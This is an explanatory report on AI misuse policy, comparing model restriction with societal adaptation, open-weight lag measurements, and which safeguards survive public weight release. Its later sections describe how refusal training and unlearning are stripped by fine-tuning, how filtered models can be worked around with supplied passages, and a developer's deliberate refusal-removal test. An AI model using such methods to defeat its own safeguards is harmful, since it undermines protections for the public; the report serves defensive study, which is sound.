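# How defences against AI misuse change as powerful models become widely available

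## Two ways to limit AI misuse: restricting models and preparing society

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm, for instance to break into computers, run frauds or design poisons. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) excludes accidents and incompetence from the term. Governments and AI companies can limit misuse by restricting models, so that fewer people obtain a dangerous capability, or by preparing society, so that the capability does less damage once people have it. The choice has become urgent because capabilities tend to appear first in a few closely held models and then, months later, in models that anyone can download.

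Finding flaws in software is the clearest recent case. Some flaws let an outsider read files or take over a machine. An exploit is a working method of attacking a system through such a flaw, and a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and gave it to selected defenders, an arrangement called trusted access. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

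Then in August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Anthropic tested both models on flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google Chrome. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might gain from tighter rules on downloadable models, which is a reason for some caution about its results. But it also has a commercial reason not to publicise that a free rival nearly matches its restricted product.

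Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. It was also a closed model, so users could reach it only through a service run by its developer or a partner. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run or alter it on their own hardware. The lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model reaching it was under five months on this one test.

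A model safeguard is a measure in or around a model that limits misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, or monitoring accounts. The developer of a closed model can use all of these and tighten them when problems appear. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computer without the developer's filters or account checks, and can train away the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that weights cannot be recalled once they are public. By contrast, an external defence, such as patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, reduces harm whatever model the attacker uses.

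### What a release adds

The danger of releasing a model depends on what people could already do without it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan calls this "malicious uplift" when the person is a criminal or a terrorist. Marginal risk is the harm to society that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. It therefore depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how good the defences are, as well as on the model itself.

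*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, establishes how large the risk is without open models, lists existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk that the release adds, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The framework's developers applied it to two kinds of misuse. They found that the marginal risk was low for one, with several workable defences, and considerable for the other, which looked hard to defend against.

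The procedure has limits, some of which its developers acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by a hypothetical 5% over its predecessor, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also reports that, in practice, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

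GLM-5.3 added little to what AI could do compared with Mythos Preview, but much more compared with what an anonymous criminal could obtain the month before. The second comparison is surely the right one for misuse. Fasano and colleagues judge that the model significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they grant that defenders can use it too.

### Changing the models or changing their surroundings

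*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws the distinction between restricting and preparing most carefully. It describes a causal chain with five links: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, a user does something potentially harmful with it, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider impact, such as deaths or economic loss.

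Measures that act on the first two links are "capability-modifying interventions". They change which capabilities exist, who gets them and with what access. Examples include refusal training, filters and keeping weights private. Adaptation acts on the remaining links, reducing the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Bernardi and colleagues compare the pair to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that still happens.

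Adaptation comes in three kinds. The same example illustrates each of them: a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient) to steal files from an arms manufacturer.

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find.
- Defence accepts that the messages will arrive and lowers the chance that they work. Software can warn staff about suspicious emails.
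- Remedy accepts that the thief gets in and limits what follows. The company can keep false and misleading documents on its servers, so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them.

For an attack on a power grid, the corresponding measures might be prosecuting the attackers across borders, fixing software flaws faster, and giving hospitals backup power.

Bernardi and colleagues argue for shifting effort towards adaptation partly because training costs are falling. Training GPT-3, a language model made by the American company OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the firm Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As the price falls, a rule that covers every developer above some level of capability has to reach smaller firms and eventually individuals. Some developers also release models without safeguards, users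 find ways around them, and thieves may take the weights of closed models. Restriction is still useful, and Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to it.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by a member of the same team, gives the somewhat encouraging example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving reduced deaths without any rationing of cars. But motor vehicles had been spreading for most of a century by then. Bernardi and colleagues note that society also took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, whereas a lag of a few months leaves far less time to adapt to AI.

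### The case for restriction

Anderljung and Hazell start from the objection to their own position. Nearly every measure that hinders bad uses also hinders good ones, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they propose to judge a measure by multiplying two ratios. Stripped of their finer subdivisions, these are:

Value ratio = total harm from misuse ÷ total value of legitimate use

Targetedness ratio = share of the harm removed ÷ share of the legitimate value lost

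One sentence in the paper inverts the targetedness ratio, but the version here follows the paper's equation. The product is the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost. If it is above 1, the measure does more good than damage, not counting the cost of running it.

Some invented numbers show how this changes as models spread. Suppose the legitimate uses of a flaw-finding model are worth ten times the harm from its misuse, so the value ratio is 0.1. A filter that removes 60% of the harm and 2% of the legitimate value has a targetedness ratio of 30 and a product of 3, meaning it prevents three times as much harm as it loses in legitimate value. If attackers can then download an equally capable model with no filter, the filter on the closed model might remove only 3% of the harm. Its targetedness ratio would drop to 1.5 and the product to 0.15, so the same filter would now lose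 more legitimate value than the harm it prevents.

Even before that happens, restrictions can block legitimate uses along with harmful ones, because developers often cannot tell them apart. A question about how to hack a particular network may come from a burglar or from the network's own security consultant. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer measures that act later, when more is known. They think restriction is warranted when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted.

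Their example of toxin design is instructive because it cuts both ways. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and reversed the penalty. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. Society has few good defences against a chemical attack, so Anderljung and Hazell would keep such programs behind a service that filters and logs its outputs, with an approval process for legitimate research. Yet the researchers had built the thing from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell concede that rogue actors might train their own models, and reply that reducing the number of people capable of an attack is still worth something. They also think that controls on chemical suppliers and synthesis companies probably matter more than controls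 on the AI. They class those controls as restrictions on capability, whereas Bernardi and colleagues would file them under avoidance, so part of the apparent disagreement between the two camps is about labels. (Anderljung is an author of both papers.)

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go much further in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They base their argument on the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. They would let a technology that favours defenders spread widely, and limit one that favours attackers if the harm could be catastrophic. They argue that biology favours the attacker because an engineered pathogen copies itself while the search for a treatment has barely begun. Critical infrastructure also favours the attacker, who needs only one overlooked flaw. Power and water systems often cannot stop for an update, or depend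 on software whose maker has gone out of business. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it, can therefore last years, and sometimes no fix ever comes.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose a nonproliferation policy modelled on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would license and track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. AI companies would protect their model weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, though Hendrycks and colleagues regard security against a superpower as implausible. Developers would add layers of safeguards and check the identity of customers who want sensitive functions. The proposal also includes an international ban on releasing the weights of any system with the skill of an expert virologist, because nobody can undo such a release.

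The argument is strongest for that last case. If one failure could kill millions and the remedy takes years to develop, even an imperfect restriction may prevent a great deal of harm. The argument is weaker for software, where a defender with the same model can find the flaw first and, in frequently updated programs, distribute the fix quickly. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who are pessimistic about patching, make an exception for programs such as Chrome.

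### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner replies to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts most of their premises: AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, and society is not ready. She rejects the conclusion that the only adequate response is an indefinite effort to stop the spread of such AI.

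Toner's reason is that training the best model of the day costs more each year, while matching any given level of performance becomes much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A policy with a "frontier target" can therefore focus on a few very large projects. Preventing misuse, though, means denying people a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid. Every year that capability requires less equipment, so more people have to be monitored. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, and controls become more invasive and less effective, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under scrutiny for the traces in the soil.

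She proposes to treat the lag as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests using it to train infrastructure operators, build the newest models into widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and stockpile protective equipment for outbreaks. She offers these as illustrations and disclaims expertise in both cybersecurity and biosecurity. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting preparation start sooner.

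Toner thinks that giving defenders better models than attackers have can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of preparation. One objection is that this advantage will always be enough, so frontier models only need to be kept closed. But even if a frontier model writes a patch in minutes, the water company still has to install it, and its systems remain vulnerable during this patch gap.

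Toner acknowledges that her approach could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to prepare. Several new threats might also arrive together. She limits her argument to human misuse and doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### Buying time, and who pays for it

The two sides are close on short delays. Toner favours keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, also to give defenders time to adapt. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two for this purpose. On a smaller scale, defenders used the months of restricted access between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to look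 for flaws.

A delay helps only to the extent that society uses it to prepare, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context. Because everyone shares the benefits of these measures, each company or agency has a reason to leave the spending to others. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the money is meant to support.

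The two approaches conflict mainly when restrictions have to last. Each year, maintaining them requires more surveillance and prevents more legitimate use, and these burdens fall unevenly. Chan wants the United States and China to adopt common restrictions on model behaviour so that malicious users cannot just choose the least restrictive system. Qi Haotian, replying in the same collection, supports cooperation but warns that a narrow focus on containment could raise barriers for late-developing economies and widen technological gaps.

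Somebody must also decide who counts as a defender. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's answer and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers. This argument serves Z.ai's business, as Anthropic's caution may serve Anthropic's, and Z.ai also planned to reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. But the complaint has substance, because a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and is not on the closed provider's list gets the capability no sooner than attackers do.

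## How capable models become widely available, and how fast

Someone without access to the best closed models can train a similar model, copy the behaviour of an existing one, download one that a developer has released, or steal one. Few attackers will train a large model themselves, but the cost of training still matters because it determines how many companies can build one, and any of those companies might release its model for anyone to download.

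### Why training gets cheaper

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in computing in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to two trends. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more calculations. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improve, so fewer calculations are needed to reach the same result. For example, developers find better network designs or a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

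Pilz and colleagues write the first trend as b = f_h(i), where i is the money spent on computing and b is the number of operations it buys. The second is p = f_a(b), where p is the performance of the resulting model. Together they give:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, which has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect). The largest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread.

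Suppose a model gains a dangerous capability once its performance passes some threshold. A company with a very large computing budget is the first to train a model that reaches it. Later a mid-sized company can afford to do the same, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that nobody else has, and it has probably also increased its spending, which widens its lead. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4 by 2023, more than twenty times the estimated cost of GPT-3.

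The lead can still shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves the results and everyone else catches up. If a harmful skill has such a ceiling, defenders with the largest model eventually lose their advantage in quality, though they may still be able to run more copies. Some dangerous capabilities could also start outside the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3. A small laboratory could be the first to build a specialised biological model of that size.

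### How fast the cost falls

The access effect reduces to a simple formula if both trends are steady:

cost(t) = cost(0) / (a × h)^t

Here cost(0) is what a capability costs to train today, and t is the number of years from now. Algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, so a = 3 means that developers need a third as many operations as the year before for the same result. Hardware price-performance improves by a factor of h each year, so h is about 1.4 if it doubles every two years.

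If a capability costs $100 million to train, roughly the figure reported for GPT-4, and a = 3, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 each year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 4.2³, or about 74, to $1.35 million. With a = 6, the yearly factor is 8.4 and the three-year factor is about 593, so the cost falls to $169,000. Doubling a therefore makes the capability eight times cheaper after three years. A well-funded company or criminal group could afford $1.35 million, and many small businesses could afford $169,000.

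The value of *a* is quite uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite two analyses of image recognition. One found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential program from 2012, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, which gives *a* = 1.7. The other extended the period to 2022 and found that the requirement halved every nine months, which gives *a* = 2.5. In the example above, these values would put the cost after three years at $7.2 million and $2.3 million respectively. The ImageNet prices imply a combined yearly factor of about 3.8, which makes *a* about 2.7 if hardware improved at its usual rate.

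A value of a = 3 is slightly above what image recognition suggests, and a = 6 is far above it. The higher value allows for the possibility that language models are improving faster than image classifiers did. Pilz and colleagues found only limited analysis of language models when they wrote. The three-year cost differs by a factor of more than 40 between a = 1.7 and a = 6, so a forecast that uses only one value is of little use.

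The right value may also depend on who is training the model. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. If leading developers keep their best methods secret, outsiders improve more slowly, at least until employees change jobs or somebody rediscovers the methods. The formula also covers only the computing for a training run, while a newcomer has to pay for skilled staff, data and failed experiments as well.

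### Shortcuts past the cost of training

Some open-weight developers seem to have needed less computing than the formula would predict. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eleventh as many, for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later. The two models have similar scores on Epoch's index of general capability (150.0 and 148.2, with heavily overlapping uncertainty). Even with a = 6, algorithmic progress over that period would cut the computing needed by a factor of less than 2.5. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and OpenAI may have used more computing than it needed. But some of the difference may be because Kimi K2.5 learned directly from other models.

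Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions or tasks to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than working out from scratch how to get good answers, since the stronger model's developer has already paid for that work. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of a given model's ability comes from distillation, because developers rarely publish their full training data.

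Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so the developer of a closed model can hinder it by limiting who can use the model and how much. Giving a model only to selected defenders also makes it harder for competitors to train on the model's answers, though they can still train on those of the best publicly available model.

Deliberate open release has a larger effect on misuse than any of these savings. On the formula, someone with $10,000 would wait more than six years to train the $100 million capability if a = 3, and more than four years if a = 6. But they do not have to wait that long if a company with more money trains the model and publishes its weights. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023, and Z.ai did it with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai is hardly a giant: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. (CAISI is the Center for AI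 Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models.)

The lag for the general public therefore depends on how quickly the best-funded open-weight developers catch up and whether they keep releasing their weights. If they withheld their best models, the lag could grow even as training kept getting cheaper.

Once the weights are public, a user only has to pay to run the model. That can still require powerful hardware. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. But developers also build smaller models that do the same work, and consumer hardware improves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People who cannot run a model at home can rent access from a hosting company.

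Theft could remove the lag. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of advanced models. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, and most criminals would then be no better off. But if a thief published them, everyone would have the model at once, and no one could have predicted this by measuring past open-weight releases.

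### How long the lag has been

Measurements from 2026 put open-weight models between four and eight months behind closed ones. The estimates differ partly because the organisations tested different things and defined catching up differently.

Epoch measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using a single score that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores, and they counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

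That test is generous, since a model can score lower 19 times out of 20 and still pass. The average lag was four months under this test, and six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score on the best estimate. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model from November 2025 that scored 153.5. On these scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But its uncertainty range ran from 148 to 159, so it could count as matching a more recent model under the generous test.

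Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results from two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier.

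The second test involved longer attacks on simulated networks. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it was bad at carrying out a long plan.

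CAISI tested the same model in the same month and reached a similar result on hacking, matching GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. On general capability, it matched GLM-5.2 to the older GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, which allows comparisons between models that were not all run on the same tests. In May, CAISI (2026) had put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall.

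Two estimates conflict on the lag of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly equalled Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit test. CAISI's parent agency put it around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of hacking ability and found a longer lag.

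| Measurement in 2026 | Open-weight model | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best available each day | General capability | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
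| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI's parent agency, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% in CAISI's tests and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private set that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 78%. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively. PortBench may also be harder, which would leave more room for the models' scores to differ. Either way, an index built mostly from public tests will tend to understate the lag.

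A lag calculated from average scores can also hide a gap at the step that matters most to an attacker. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on the Chrome flaws that Anthropic also used to test GLM-5.3. The scoring gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, and Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

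Evaluators also choose different points of comparison. AISI looked for the closed model whose results were closest to those of GLM-5.2, while Epoch compared each open-weight model with the best closed score at every earlier date. The closed frontier can be hard to define when a developer restricts its best model to a few customers or keeps it internal. Epoch leaves out models without enough public benchmark results, and warns that this may make the lag look shorter than it is.

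The lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI and CAISI compared release dates, which gives the lag on the day the open-weight model came out. The lag then grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model is released. Epoch's daily average includes these waiting periods. On AISI's short tasks, the lag was four months when GLM-5.2 came out in June. By late July, just before the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 were due, it would have been more than five months.

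A sudden advance among closed models can also take time to show up in the measured lag. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. AISI therefore cautioned that GLM-5.2's short lag did not show how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months on hacking, so that lag had shortened by July 2026. On general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its later figure. Both results can be right, because open-weight developers may have caught up faster in hacking than in other skills. But these changes are small compared with the effect of using a different test.

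These figures support a rough planning assumption of four to eight months for the kinds of tasks tested. A difference of one or two months between studies is too small to treat as a real change.

### What a benchmark lag omits

These studies do not quite measure when attackers will be able to use a capability in practice, which is what defenders want to know. Lower running costs can make an open-weight model more useful to an attacker than its test score suggests. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight one, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The gap was smaller between GLM-5.2, at $6.12 per task, and Opus 4.6, at $15.17. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and other hosting companies may charge more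 or less.

A model's performance also depends on the instructions and software around it, such as programs that let it use tools or keep track of a long task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai. AISI did not optimise its set-up for each open-weight model, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. Users can keep improving these instructions and software after a release, so a model may become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

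AISI's simulated attacks also leave out obstacles that real attackers face. The simulations start with the attacker holding a foothold in the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real attacker has to choose a target, get in, avoid detection and turn the access into money or damage.

Skilled users may need to do very little of this work by hand. In one Anthropic test that Kumari describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from known flaws in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. But that attention came from security researchers, who know how to choose a promising flaw and recognise when a model has gone wrong. A novice with the same model might need much longer, or fail. Experienced criminals could therefore benefit within days of a release, while the wider group of people with little skill may have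 to wait for easier tools or better models.

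## Which model safeguards survive when weights are public

Some safeguards are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps them until somebody alters it. The rest work only if whoever runs the model applies them.

Before training a model, the developer can filter the training data by removing documents on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, so the model never learns from them. Every copy of the weights then has the same gap in knowledge. Someone with a copy can fill the gap by training the model further, but has to find suitable documents first.

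Refusal training, in which the developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests, comes after the model has learned from its data. A downloaded copy will also decline these requests until somebody trains it not to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo this training. Well-meaning users can also weaken the refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for their own purposes. Most criminals would not need to train anything themselves, because one skilled team can remove the refusals and upload the altered model for everyone else.

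Classifiers are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Developers sometimes publish a classifier along with the weights. This helps businesses that want to avoid accidents, but criminals will leave it off.

Identity checks, account monitoring and bans let a developer reserve risky functions for some customers, look for patterns of abuse in an account's activity, and close the account. These safeguards do not work against someone running a private copy of the model, who has no account to monitor or close.

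| Safeguard | What it acts on | Who operates it | Does it work on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | What the model learns | The developer, before training | Yes, until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to harmful requests | The developer, after the main training | Until someone removes it, which is usually easy |
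| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Identity checks | Who gets access | The developer or a hosting company | No |
| Account monitoring | Patterns of use | The developer or a hosting company | No |
| Bans | A customer's access | The developer or a hosting company | No |

Closed models have a milder version of the same problem. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers, which can override its refusals. But the developer can still see which account did the fine-tuning.

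### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Earlier research found that fine-tuning tends to add only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, and that a little further training brings the old ability back. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge after training, have much the same weakness, and researchers have broken the best of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. If the model never learned the material, an attacker must teach it from the beginning.

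In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering a model's training data creates a safeguard that survives when the weights are public. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered data, and the others from data with text related to biological weapons removed.

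The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen" and let through those containing fewer than two of them, which made up over 90% of the collection. A small classifier then checked the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search flagged.

The researchers then measured what the models did not know, using a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a second test in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their scores outside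 biology did not noticeably fall.

Next the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of the best earlier safeguards, which scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful material.

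Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. The public question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous text would need rarer expertise. This argument seems fair for novices. A government laboratory could write the text itself, though it would also gain less from the model.

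Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well, so an attacker could get around the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage can read it without help. That is true of a simple fact, but a filtered model might still explain a virology paper that a novice may find but not understand. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages. No combination of defences held up when the attacker used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

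Filtering training data also seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing abusive behaviour, which requires no special facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic answers than unfiltered ones.

### Follow-up work in 2026

These results all come from fairly small models that weren't trained as chatbots, so much depends on whether filtering still works in larger ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises an encouraging finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, about 400 times as many.

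In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and, at intervals during the same training, adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one as after filtering alone. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, but this loss shrank relative to the protection as models grew. If the same multiple held for weapons-related biology, the shortage of good text would become a serious obstacle, but a test on a small model and a different subject is not enough to assume that it does.

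Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, no one had yet tested how easily further training could fill these gaps.

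### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also estimate before release how dangerous an attacker could make the model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable training data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. By comparison, the computing for O'Brien and colleagues' attack would have cost only $340, even at an assumed $10 per chip-hour.

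The researchers first trained the model further to remove its refusals. Afterwards, it refused almost none of the unsafe requests and still performed as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist datasets, and another on 264 hacking puzzles like those students and professionals solve in competitions.

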